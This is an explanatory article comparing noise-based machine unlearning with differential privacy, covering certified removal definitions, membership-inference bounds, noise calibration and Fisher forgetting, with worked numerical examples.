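# How noise-based machine unlearning resembles differential privacy, and where the resemblance fails

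## Background: forgetting data, differential privacy and calibrated noise

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training records from a trained model. Much of the demand comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask an organisation to delete their personal data. An organisation that complies will usually erase the records from its database, but this does not change any model it has already trained on them. A company may also want to use unlearning after discovering copyrighted text in its training data, or examples that somebody planted to corrupt the model.

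### Why deleting the record is not enough

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model fits its training records. Each record influences the parameters, and erasing the record afterwards does not reverse that influence. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) write in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* that a trained model "implicitly stores information about its training data". Models sometimes reproduce this information word for word. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that the South Korean company Scatter Lab trained on people's KakaoTalk messages. The chatbot repeated private conversations to its users, although the company had tried to remove identifying details.

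The records to be deleted form the forget set, and the records that stay form the retain set. The most direct way to unlearn the forget set is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set. The new model has never seen the deleted records, so nobody can dispute that their influence is gone. However, Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) write in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* that retraining a modern deep-learning model can take up to several weeks and cost millions of dollars. Deletion requests also keep arriving, so the model would have to be retrained repeatedly.

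Exact unlearning gets the same result as full retraining with less computation, typically by organising the original training so that a deletion affects only part of it. For example, a developer can split the data into shards, train a separate sub-model on each, and retrain only the sub-model whose shard contained the deleted record. "The same result" means the same probability distribution over models, because starting weights and data order are random and two retraining runs on identical data produce different models.

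Approximate unlearning edits the existing model with little computation, and the result only has to be near what retraining would have produced. "Near" then needs a definition. Guo and colleagues give an example that rules out the most natural one, a small distance between the two sets of parameters. Suppose a linear model has one weight per input feature, and each training record involves a single feature that no other record uses. Retraining without record 7 leaves weight 7 at exactly zero, while an approximate edit might shrink it to 0.001. The two models are almost identical, but anyone who sees the 0.001 knows that record 7 was in the data.

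Adding random noise fixes this. If weight 7 carries random noise of size 0.1 in both the edited model and a retrained one, a reading of 0.001 or 0.08 doesn't prove which model it came from. The useful standard is therefore whether an observer can tell the two models apart.

Membership inference is an attack that tries to work out from a model whether a given record was in its training data. Two rates describe how well the attack works. The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the attacker flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that the attacker flags by mistake. The two rates are equal for an attacker who guesses at random.

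Real attacks are often weak. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) tested which published attacks stay reliable when only one in ten candidate records was in the training data. An attack passed on a dataset if at least 95% of the records it flagged were true members. Of 61 attack-dataset pairs, 16 passed, and several of those correctly identified only one to three members. But attacks improve, and a published model remains exposed to them, so there is reason to want a guarantee that covers every possible attack, including those not yet invented.

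### Differential privacy

The mathematics starts with two random outputs, P and Q. Each could be a number, a table or a whole trained model. P and Q are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[P ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Q ∈ S] + δ

and the same inequality holds with P and Q swapped. In words: whatever event an observer looks for, it is at most e^ε times as likely under one output as under the other, give or take δ. With ε = 0 and δ = 0 the two distributions are identical. A larger ε lets them drift apart.

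The δ allows for rare events where the bound on the ratio fails, and it has to be very small. A procedure that published one randomly chosen record out of n in full would satisfy the condition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so practitioners usually choose a δ well below 1/n.

A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if M(D) and M(D′) are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. D′ may lack a record that D contains or have a different one in its place; unlearning concerns the first case. The condition has to hold for all possible datasets, however unlike the real one they are.

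Differential privacy limits how much the result of an analysis can depend on any one person's record, but people can still learn things about you from that result. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) give the example of a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurer reads the study and raises the premium. The smoker may well be worse off, but by their account the study leaked nothing about the smoker, because it would have reached the same conclusion without the smoker's record.

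How much protection a given ε buys is easiest to see from the attacker's side. If a training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then at any false-positive rate the true-positive rate is at most the smaller of

e^ε · FPR + δ and 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − FPR − δ),

a standard result that Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) restate in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*. There is a matching limit on belief, which *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives: seeing the model can multiply the attacker's odds that a record was in the data by at most e^ε. The table works out both limits for δ = 0.

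| ε | e^ε | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% | 23% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% | 95% | 69% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 94% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.995% | 99.96% |

At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags one in a hundred people outside the training data can correctly identify fewer than three in a hundred of the people in it. At ε = 10, the guarantee does not rule out an attack that is almost always right.

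A single (ε, δ) pair can overstate the risk from an attacker, because a typical procedure satisfies a whole family of such pairs at once and quoting only one discards information. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) examines a model trained with DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, which adds noise to every training step. Based only on the model's pair at δ = 0.00001, an attacker's true-positive rate could be as high as 99.95% at a 10% false-positive rate. The full analysis lowers that bound to 61%.

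The 2020 United States census is a similar case. The Census Bureau published ε = 19.61 for its redistricting data, a value that by itself barely restricts an attacker. The Bureau had converted that number from another guarantee, which Terada and colleagues analyzed directly. They found that at a 1% false-positive rate, the original guarantee protects about as well as ε = 4.25 would, which caps the attacker's true-positive rate at roughly 70%.

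Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, accepts such conversions because only the order of magnitude of ε matters and a slightly loose figure does little harm. But the gap between 61% and 99.95% seems too large to call slight. Unlearning papers also mostly state a single pair, so it makes sense to read their ε as an upper limit on the risk. A small ε means the risk is low, but a large one may reflect either a weak guarantee or a crude summary of a stronger one.

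### How much noise

Fioretto and colleagues use the example of a small firm to show how exact statistics can expose one person's data. The firm has 25 employees and announces an average salary of $500,000. It hires Rick, and the average becomes $505,000. Anyone can now use a differencing attack, which compares the two averages, to work out that Rick earns $630,000. If the firm had added random noise to both averages, the $5,000 rise might have been due to chance rather than Rick's salary. The example also suggests that the noise has to be large enough to hide the shift that one person can cause.

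Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006) turned this into a rule in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. Let f be the computation whose result somebody wants to publish. Its global sensitivity is the largest change in the result when one record changes, over all possible datasets:

Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖, over all D and D′ that differ in one record.

The Gaussian mechanism publishes f(D) plus noise from a normal distribution with mean zero. If f returns a list of numbers, such as the weights of a model, each number gets its own independent noise. The standard deviation is

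σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

and the output is then (ε, δ)-differentially private. Doubling the sensitivity doubles the noise, and so does halving ε. By comparison δ is cheap: cutting it from 0.00001 to 0.0000000001 adds only about 41%.

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and its owner wants to publish their mean. The mean can be treated as a model with a single parameter, and "training" it means taking the average. Removing one number changes the mean by the difference between that number and the average of the other 999, divided by 1,000. Since that difference cannot exceed 1, the sensitivity is 0.001. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the square root is about 4.84, so the noise needs a standard deviation of about 0.0048.

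This much noise changes the result only slightly, so a true mean of 0.400 might come out as 0.396 or 0.405. If the 1,000 numbers are a random sample from a larger population, the sampling error in the mean already has a standard deviation of up to 0.016, so the privacy noise may be the smaller of the two errors. Fewer records require more noise, since the sensitivity of a mean over 100 numbers is ten times as large.

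The formula has been proven only for ε up to 1, and even there it adds more noise than necessary. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) derives the exact condition that the noise has to meet for any ε. For the mean, solving this condition gives a standard deviation of about 0.0037 instead of 0.0048. The older formula is still used because it fits on one line, and it appears in much of the unlearning literature.

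Differential privacy has three general properties that make it convenient to build on.

- **Post-processing.** Nothing that anyone does to a private output, without going back to the data, can weaken the guarantee. Rounding the noisy mean is harmless, and so is feeding it into another program.
- **Group privacy.** A procedure that is ε-differentially private for one record is kε-differentially private for k records together (if δ is not zero, it grows too). A comfortable ε = 1 for one person becomes ε = 10 for a group of ten. To keep ε = 1 for all ten, the owner of the 1,000 numbers would have to allow for a shift of 0.01 and add noise of about 0.048.
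- **Composition.** The costs of several releases from the same data add up, in ε and in δ. Publishing the mean twice with fresh noise gives ε = 2 and δ = 0.00002, and the sum still holds if somebody chooses the second computation after seeing the first result. It mounts quickly: Apple's first deployment advertised a budget of 1 but, according to Cyffers, allowed 16 per person per day.

### The question for unlearning

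The noise barely affects the accuracy of a mean, but it can make a large model much less accurate. Cyffers reports that the best ordinary models classify around 90% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, while a model trained with differential privacy throughout reaches 39.2%, even at the fairly lax privacy setting of ε = 8. Few developers will accept such a loss of accuracy just because some users may later ask for their data to be deleted.

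Approximate unlearning uses noise in much the same way, but after training. The developer edits the trained model, works out how far it could still be from a retrained one, and adds enough noise to hide that difference. The guarantee is usually stated with the same parameters, ε and δ. However, differential privacy has to hide the difference between any two neighbouring datasets, whereas unlearning only compares the edited model with one made from the same retain set. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, infer that the noise has to hide only the removed data, not the retained data, so less noise may be enough. This raises the question of whether unlearning is differential privacy with a smaller scope.

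## Indistinguishable from retraining: how the definition borrows from differential privacy

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, gave the first definition of deletion that works for randomised training. For every dataset and every record in it, they require the model produced by deleting the record to have the same probability distribution as a model trained without it. In an appendix they relax this to approximate deletion and consider differential privacy as a way to achieve it, but leave the details to future work. Guo and colleagues then based a definition, which they call certified removal, on the inequality from differential privacy. Later definitions are mostly variations on theirs.

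### Certified removal beside differential privacy

Let A be a training procedure, D a dataset and x a record in it. A removal procedure M receives the trained model A(D), the dataset and the record, and returns a new model. M performs ε-certified removal for A if, for every D, every x in D and every set T of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] / Pr[A(D∖x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε

where D∖x means D without x. Differential privacy with δ = 0, in the same notation, requires

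e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[A(D) ∈ T] / Pr[A(D′) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε

for every D and D′ that differ in one record. Guo and colleagues also give a version with δ, in which M(A(D), D, x) and A(D∖x) have to be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable.

The two definitions use the same inequality but put different probabilities in the ratio. The inequality limits an attacker in the same way, but in unlearning the attacker tries to tell whether a model was trained without x or had x removed afterwards.

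Differential privacy compares the outputs of the same algorithm, A, on any two neighbouring datasets. Each dataset has many neighbours, which have neighbours of their own, so the condition limits how much A's output can differ between any two datasets, and no single record can affect it much. Certified removal only compares outputs that share a retain set. It doesn't limit how much outputs can differ between retain sets, so the unlearned model may depend on the retained records to any degree.

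A differentially private procedure also has to protect everyone in advance, because nobody knows at training time who will later ask for deletion. The unlearning algorithm M receives the record to be deleted as an input, so it can estimate what that record contributed to the model and subtract it, which leaves much less for the noise to hide.

Differential privacy is a property of A alone, whereas certified removal is a property of A and M together. The original model A(D) may expose x completely, as long as M sufficiently removes x's influence after a deletion request. The definition therefore doesn't protect people who never request deletion.

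The last difference is that differential privacy treats the two outputs alike, while certified removal makes one of them, A(D∖x), the reference that the other has to match. Much of the later disagreement about definitions concerns whether this is the right reference.

### A private model needs no unlearning

Suppose A is (ε, δ)-differentially private. D and D∖x differ in one record, so A(D) and A(D∖x) are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. Certified removal puts no restriction on how M works, so M may return A(D) unchanged, and the guarantee holds with the same ε and δ. The developer can therefore answer the request without changing the model. Guo and colleagues write that if training never memorised the data, "we need not worry about removing that data".

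The proof compares D with D∖x, so it needs the version of differential privacy in which a neighbouring dataset D′ may lack a record that D contains. Many papers count two datasets as neighbours only if they have the same size and differ in one record. A procedure can satisfy that version and still publish the exact number of training records, which reveals whether it was trained on D or D∖x. Ginart and colleagues warn that a deletion should hide the size of the dataset, which differential privacy need not do.

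Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) restate the result for neural networks in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*. They find it attractive for these models because differential privacy assumes nothing about the shape of the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Most other proofs of unlearning assume a convex loss, which has a single valley, but a neural network's loss has many.

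Group privacy extends the argument from one record to m records, but the noise required grows quickly. To keep ε = 1 for any 100 deletions, the mean of 1,000 numbers from the earlier example would need noise of about 0.48, roughly half the range of the data, which would make the published mean useless. Zhang and colleagues define differential privacy directly for datasets that differ in b records. This simplifies the theorem's statement, but the noise still has to cover all b records.

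Ginart and colleagues point out that the developer also has to choose the group size before training, when nobody knows how many deletion requests will come. If the noise covers 100 deletions, the guarantee weakens with the 101st. And if the developer sets a different group size for each model, the size may reveal something about how many people have had their data deleted.

In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues compare unlearning methods by deletion capacity, the largest number of records a developer can delete while the model's expected error on new data stays within 0.01 of the best possible. For a model with d parameters and n training records, methods based on differential privacy can delete on the order of n/√d records. With a million records and 10,000 parameters, this is about 10,000 deletions, ignoring constants. For convex losses, Sekhari and colleagues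 give a method that uses the records being deleted and reaches n/d^(1/4), or about 100,000 deletions in the same example. In *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, Huang and Canonne (2023) closed the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds for the private methods, so a better analysis of those methods won't raise their capacity to n/d^(1/4).

### Unlearning does not make a model private

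Guo and colleagues show that certified removal does not imply differential privacy, so the two are not equivalent. Their counterexample is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training records and gives each new case the label of the most similar stored record. This classifier is not differentially private, but deleting a stored record leaves exactly the classifier that training without that record would have produced, so it satisfies certified removal with ε = 0.

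The same classifier provides no differential privacy. Suppose x is a patient with a rare diagnosis, and the most similar other patient is healthy. Anyone who knows x's other details can enter them as a new case. The classifier returns the rare diagnosis if x is on the list and "healthy" if not. They can therefore tell D from D∖x with certainty from one query, which no finite ε allows unless δ is 1, and that would make the guarantee empty.

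Ginart and colleagues use an even simpler example, a procedure that prints its entire dataset. It offers no privacy, but it supports perfect deletion because it can print the dataset again without the deleted record. They conclude that deletion and privacy are hard for different reasons. With unlimited computing power, deletion would be trivial because the developer could always retrain, but privacy would still be difficult because it limits what the output may contain. Guo and colleagues see certified removal as a compromise between retraining, where each deletion takes a lot of computation, and differential privacy, where deletion takes none but the model is less accurate.

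Deleting a number from a stored mean shows how much the developer gains from knowing the departing record. Sekhari and colleagues give the rule: multiply the mean by the count, subtract the departing numbers and divide by the new count. If 1,000 numbers have a mean of 0.400 and a person whose number is 0.9 leaves, the new mean is (400 − 0.9)/999, or about 0.3995. This is exact unlearning with no noise. Besides the 0.9, which the person can supply with the request, the developer needs only the old mean and the count, not the other 999 numbers.

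If the developer ignores this information and treats the model the same way regardless of which records are deleted, the unlearning guarantee becomes differential privacy for groups of m records, as Sekhari and colleagues observe. The treated model then has to look the same with and without every possible U, the set of deleted records, because the developer uses neither U nor any stored information about the rest. Heinzler and colleagues cite a related result from Huang and Canonne that, in the worst case, unlearning with no stored information about the data cannot fundamentally improve on differential privacy. So the difference between the two guarantees seems to come mainly from what the developer knows when the deletion request arrives.

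In this sense, unlearning is "a generalized and weaker form of Differential Privacy". Golatkar, Achille and Soatto used that phrase in 2019 for a condition that measures the gap differently, by an average called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Certified unlearning still protects the content of the deleted record. Suppose two datasets have the same retain set, but one also contains x and the other y. After the deletion, each model is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the same reference, so the two models are (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-indistinguishable from each other. Heinzler and colleagues credit this result to later work on auditing. When ε is small, someone who sees only the unlearned model can hardly tell whether the deleted record was x or y.

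### Two hard cases

A good definition should reject methods that leave traces of a record and accept methods that leave none. Certified removal meets the first requirement. In the linear model described earlier, an approximate edit leaves weight 7 at 0.001 instead of zero. Let T be the set of all models in which weight 7 is not zero. The edited model is in T with probability 1 and the retrained model with probability 0, so no finite ε satisfies the definition. Shrinking the weight further, say to 0.000001, doesn't help because the probabilities stay the same.

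Once noise is added, the distance between the two models starts to matter, and whether a leftover of 0.001 is harmless depends on how large it is compared with the noise. If weight 7 carries Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both models, the standard formula gives ε ≈ 0.05 at δ = 0.00001. With a standard deviation of 0.005, ε is close to 1 at the same δ.

Both models need this noise, however, and under Guo and colleagues' definition one of them is the output of ordinary training. If training is deterministic, A(D∖x) is a single point, and for any useful δ an unlearning method satisfies the definition only if it returns exactly that point. A developer who wants to unlearn approximately must therefore add randomness to the original training, even if no deletion request ever arrives.

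*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) describes the other case. A curator, the person or company that holds the data, answers every deletion request by publishing the same untrained model. The model doesn't depend on any data, so it cannot reveal anything about the deleted record. Yet this method fails certified removal, because retraining would almost never produce that model.

Chourasia and Shah call this method useless, so excluding it arguably does no harm, but the definition can also exclude useful methods. Suppose the curator responds to a request by training a smaller network that needs less compute from scratch on the retain set. The new network may work well, but it still fails the definition because anyone can tell a small network from a large one. This failure doesn't matter to the person who asked for deletion, since the new network has never seen their record.

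*Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite view. It allows many ways to measure the distance between two models but holds that "the baseline is always retraining" on the retain set. On this view, other changes to a model may serve practical purposes, but they aren't unlearning. Requiring this baseline makes sense if the aim is to learn what the model would have been like without certain data, for example after somebody has planted corrupt examples. If the aim is to protect the person whose record was deleted, the requirement is stricter than necessary, because any model produced without direct or indirect access to that record protects them just as well as a retrained one.

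### Choosing the reference

Ginart et al. and Guo et al. both use A(D∖x), the original training procedure run on the retain set, as the reference. This choice is the easiest to explain to someone who wants their data deleted, because the model will look as if it had never been trained on that data. Its main drawback is the noise in the original training.

Ginart and colleagues' approximate version is also one-sided. Deletion cannot produce any set of models much more often than retraining does, but it can produce some sets less often, or never. An observer who sees a model that deletion never produces can then conclude that the developer trained it from scratch. If the observer were trying to tell whether a record was deleted or never used, this would reveal that it was never used. Guo and colleagues remove the asymmetry by requiring the inequality in both directions.

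Sekhari and colleagues change the reference. Write U for the forget set and T(D) for whatever the developer has stored about the data, such as an average. (This T has nothing to do with the sets of models above.) They compare

M(U, A(D), T(D)) with M(∅, A(D∖U), T(D∖U)),

where ∅ is an empty request. In other words, the reference is a retrained model that has also gone through the unlearning procedure, with nothing to delete. M can now add the noise to both models, and A can stay free of noise. The developer pays the price in accuracy only when a deletion request comes in. The older comparison remains available as a special case, in which M merely adds noise to the retrained model when the request is empty.

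*A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) adopts the definition for this reason. The paper applies it to developers who no longer have their training data and instead estimate the stored information from similar data. The less similar the substitute data, the more noise they add. In practice, the developer also has to estimate the similarity, which weakens the guarantee.

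This reference also has a drawback. The developer will normally publish the accurate model without noise before the first deletion request. The certificate doesn't cover a comparison with that model, so an observer who notices noise in a later one may infer that somebody has asked for deletion. The certificate hides who asked, but it hides the fact that anybody asked only if the developer also adds noise when there is nothing to delete.

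The definition also doesn't require the model to be useful. If M always returns the same untrained model, both sides of the comparison are identical and the method passes with ε = 0. Chourasia and Shah have to modify their counterexample to make it fail, so that M returns one fixed model for an empty request and a different fixed model for any other. I think this version should fail, because the second model reveals that a deletion took place.

 

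Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, go further and don't specify which algorithm the unlearned model must be compared with. Their definition requires only that there is some algorithm that uses the retain set but not the forget set, and whose output is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the unlearned model. This "certifying algorithm" appears only in the proof, so nobody has to run it. If it is ordinary training, the definition reduces to that of Guo and colleagues. If it is training followed by a request to delete nothing, the definition reduces to that of Sekhari and colleagues.

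Both the untrained model and the smaller network satisfy this definition. The definition captures the deleted person's privacy more directly than the earlier versions, but a certificate no longer implies that the model resembles a retrained one. The developer has to show separately that the model performs well. Two methods with the same ε may also have different references, in which case their certificates don't mean quite the same thing. Koloskova and colleagues mostly use Sekhari and colleagues' reference, which avoids this problem.

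Even a procedure that uses only the retain set may reveal something about the deleted record x. If people decide whether to leave after seeing what a published model reveals about x, then who stays depends on x. Chourasia and Shah therefore use a reference computed without the deleted record or any requests that it influenced. Ginart and colleagues had avoided the problem by assuming that requests do not depend on the model.

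Some papers keep the same reference but measure closeness differently. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes a version based on Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α and gives more weight to the most revealing outcomes as α increases. A bound of ε on this divergence converts to ε + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) in the usual notation. For example, a bound of 0.5 converts to about 1.1 when α = 20 and δ = 0.00001. Chourasia and Shah point out that Rényi divergence is not symmetric, so a bound in one direction gives only one of the two inequalities.

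### What carries over from differential privacy

The post-processing property of differential privacy also holds for unlearning, in a stronger form. Under differential privacy, further computation on a private output preserves the guarantee only if it doesn't use the data again. In unlearning, the retain set is the same on both sides of the comparison, so later computations may use it freely. Koloskova and colleagues describe the forget set as "private" and the retain set as "public". A developer can therefore continue to train an unlearned model on the retained records without weakening the certificate for the deleted ones.

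The same property gives a bound for successive deletions. Suppose M removes x and then y, and that nobody chose these requests based on an earlier model. After the first step, the model is ε-indistinguishable from one trained without x. The second step applies the same computation to both, so they remain ε-indistinguishable. Removing y from the model trained without x gives a result ε-indistinguishable from retraining without either record. After both deletions, the model is therefore 2ε-indistinguishable from one retrained without x and y. After m deletions the bound is mε, much as in group privacy.

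This total applies only to the last model. Composition in differential privacy also limits what someone can learn from all the published outputs together, and certified unlearning has no such rule. The original model may have exposed the record, and the certificate does not cover what an observer learns by comparing that model with the unlearned one. Chourasia and Shah prove that even the models published after the deletion can each satisfy the guarantee while the whole series reveals the deleted record.

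| Property | Differential privacy | Certified unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Post-processing | Holds if the computation does not go back to the data | Holds, even if the computation uses the retain set |
| Limit on an attacker who sees one model | Covers every record in the data | Covers deleted records, in models published after the deletion |
| Several records | ε grows with the size of the group | ε grows with the number of successive deletions, for the last model only |
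| Composition over successive releases | Holds: ε and δ add up | Does not hold |
| Choices that depend on earlier outputs | Covered by composition | Not covered in general |

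## Fisher forgetting: noise in the weights that the retained data do not need

Adding noise to a model's weights can hide what a deleted record contributed, but the developer has to decide which weights to add it to. A neural network's accuracy depends on some weights far more than on others. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) put most of the noise into the weights that matter least for the retained data. They call this Fisher forgetting, after the Fisher information, the statistic they use to find those weights.

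### A condition on the scrubbed weights

Golatkar and colleagues apply a random function S to the trained weights, a step they call scrubbing. The reference is a model trained on the retain set alone and then changed by a second function, S₀, which makes no use of the forget set. In Fisher forgetting both functions add noise. Let P be the distribution of the scrubbed weights and Q the distribution of the reference weights. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

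KL(P ‖ Q) = the average of ln(P(w)/Q(w)) over weights w drawn from P.

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, which would be perfect forgetting. It is measured in nats. One bit, the most information a yes-or-no answer can convey, is about 0.69 nats.

An attacker may look at something simpler than the full list of weights, such as the model's confidence on one photograph or the number of training passes it needs to relearn the deleted images. The paper calls any such measurement a readout function and proves that the KL divergence between the readout's distributions under P and Q never exceeds the divergence between P and Q. A readout puts many settings of the weights into one group, for example all settings that give 90% confidence on the photograph. Within a group, settings that are more likely under P can partly offset settings that are more likely under Q, so grouping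 can lose information but never add it. A small divergence between the weight distributions therefore limits what an attacker can learn from any measurement, including one that uses the weights directly. This result is the counterpart of post-processing in differential privacy.

Golatkar and colleagues call their condition weaker than differential privacy for two reasons. Like certified removal, the condition covers only the records selected for deletion. It also applies only after scrubbing, so the original training needs no noise. They think differential privacy is often too hard to enforce in deep learning and not always necessary.

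The condition also differs from differential privacy in using an average. If a procedure is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, the ratio P/Q never exceeds e^ε, so the KL divergence is at most ε and the condition is weaker. This does not follow when δ is positive. Publishing one random record in full satisfies differential privacy with a small δ, but the KL divergence is infinite, because record x can be published only if it is in the data.

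### Trading accuracy for forgetting

Enough noise will bring the KL divergence as close to zero as anyone likes, and will also ruin the model. The method therefore minimises a sum, the Forgetting Lagrangian:

(average loss of the scrubbed model on the retain set) + λ · KL(P ‖ Q)

The number λ sets how much additional error a developer accepts to remove each nat of information. A larger λ leaves less information but causes more errors.

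Nobody can write down P and Q for a real network, because they depend on every way that training might have gone. The local forgetting bound gets around this. A random seed fixes the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. Training twice with the same seed, once on all the data and once on the retain set, gives two definite points, w and w′. Adding Gaussian noise with covariance Σ to both gives two bell curves of the same shape, and their KL divergence has a simple formula:

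½ (w − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w′)

For a single weight, this is half the squared shift divided by the variance of the noise. The average over seeds is an upper bound on the true divergence, and it can be too high because an attacker who doesn't know the seed also doesn't know which two points to compare.

The bound is useful only if w and w′ are close. Golatkar and colleagues assume a small forget set and stable training, meaning that adding or removing a few records hardly changes the final weights. To make stability more plausible, they pre-train the network on other data and then fine-tune it, which gives the two runs less time to diverge, but the bound doesn't cover any information in the pre-training data.

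The next step is to find the best noise. Near a good solution, moving a weight by t raises the retained loss by about ½bt², where b is the curvature of the loss in that weight. A weight with high curvature is stiff, because small changes to it do a lot of damage, while a weight with low curvature is flat. Noise with variance s² costs ½bs² on average. If the forgotten data typically shifted the weight by σ, the forgetting term is ½λσ²/s². The sum of the two is smallest at s² = √(λσ²/b), or for all weights together

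Σ = √(λσ²) · B^(−1/2),

where B is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the retained loss. This version assumes that the shift has the same typical size in every direction.

Suppose a model has two weights, a stiff one with curvature 100 and a flat one with curvature 0.01, and λσ² = 1. The noise variances are then 0.1 and 10, with standard deviations of about 0.32 and 3.2. If the forgotten data shifted each weight by 1, the bound is ½ · 1/0.1 = 5 nats for the stiff weight and ½ · 1/10 = 0.05 nats for the flat one. The noise adds 5 to the retained loss through the stiff weight and 0.05 through the flat one. Lowering the stiff weight's bound to 0.05 nats would require raising its noise variance to 10, which would increase its added loss from 5 to 500, or 10,000 times the flat weight's added loss for the same bound.

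### The Fisher information in place of the Hessian

The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries. It can also contain negative curvatures, for which the formula makes no sense. Golatkar and colleagues replace it with the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predictions react to a small change in the weights:

F = average of ∇ln p(y|x) · ∇ln p(y|x)ᵀ,

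with x from the retain set and the label y drawn from the model's own predictions. F has no negative curvatures, and for some models, such as logistic regression, it equals the Hessian. They store only its diagonal, one number per weight.

The theory behind Fisher forgetting also includes a correction that moves the weights towards those of a retrained model before adding noise. This correction is a Newton step like the one Guo and colleagues certify for simpler models. The diagonal approximation of the Fisher matrix was good enough for choosing the noise but too crude for the Newton step, so Fisher forgetting skips the step and only adds noise.

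The formula makes the standard deviation proportional to F^(−1/4), but F^(−1/2), which puts even more of the noise into flat weights, worked better in the experiments. This is probably because forgotten data don't shift all weights equally. If the typical squared shift is proportional to 1/b, so that flat weights move further, the same minimisation gives a variance proportional to 1/b and a standard deviation proportional to b^(−1/2).

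A second version, variational forgetting, does without the formula. It searches by gradient descent for the largest noise that the retained loss will tolerate, minimising

(average retained loss under the noise) − λ · ln|Σ|,

where |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance and grows with the overall amount of noise. For a loss with constant curvature the answer is again a variance proportional to 1/b. The search may work better where the loss is irregular and the curvature at a single point is misleading.

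### Does the forgotten information sit in the flat weights?

Neither version uses the forget set to choose the noise. Both rely on the premise that information about the forgotten data sits mainly in weights that have little effect on the retained data's loss. The two-weight model can test this premise if we add a forgotten record to it. Suppose the retained data's loss is lowest when a weight is 0, with curvature b, and the forgotten record's loss is lowest when that weight is 1, with curvature 1. Training on everything gives a weight of 1/(1 + b), and training without the record gives 0. The table shows the results for several kinds of record, with λσ² = 1 as before.

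| Forgotten data | Retained curvature b | Shift | Noise (standard deviation) | Bound in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier that prefers 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.2 | 0.05 |
| Outlier that prefers 100 | 0.01 | 99 | 3.2 | 490 |
| Record with a retained twin that also prefers 1 | 1.01 | 0.005 | 1.0 | 0.00001 |
| Record with a retained twin that prefers −1 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| One record using a shared feature | 100 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.0005 |
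| 100 records using a shared feature | 100 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 1.25 |

The premise that the retained data do not need the weight fits an outlier best. Few other records depend on the weight, so the outlier can move it almost to the value that fits the outlier best, and Fisher forgetting adds a lot of noise there. But the amount of noise doesn't depend on how far the outlier moved the weight, so an extreme record can remain plainly visible unless the developer raises λ, which adds noise to every weight.

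Later experiments support the idea that networks store memorised records in flat directions, where a direction is a combination of weights that change together. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed flat directions from three layers of a language model with seven billion parameters. They tested it on training passages selected because the original model could almost always complete them word for word. The edited model completed 3.4% of them. They propose that each memorised record has steep curvature in a direction of its own. Averaging over many records makes the curvature in these directions nearly vanish, while directions that many records share stay steep.

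So a "flat" direction is one that few retained records depend on, though those few may depend on it heavily. The same edit left logical reasoning at 95–106% of its previous level, but arithmetic and recall of facts without a source text fell to 66–74% and 74–86% of their previous levels. The largest drop was in rare facts, where accuracy on which person runs which company fell by 78%. Merullo and colleagues deleted directions instead of adding noise to them, but heavy noise would probably harm the same abilities.

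Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, found that the pattern depends on the layer. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, plus 500 images of noise with random labels, which the network could only memorise. Keeping only the 45 stiffest directions of the first layer preserved nearly all the accuracy on real photographs, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. In the last layer, both accuracies rose together as they kept more directions.

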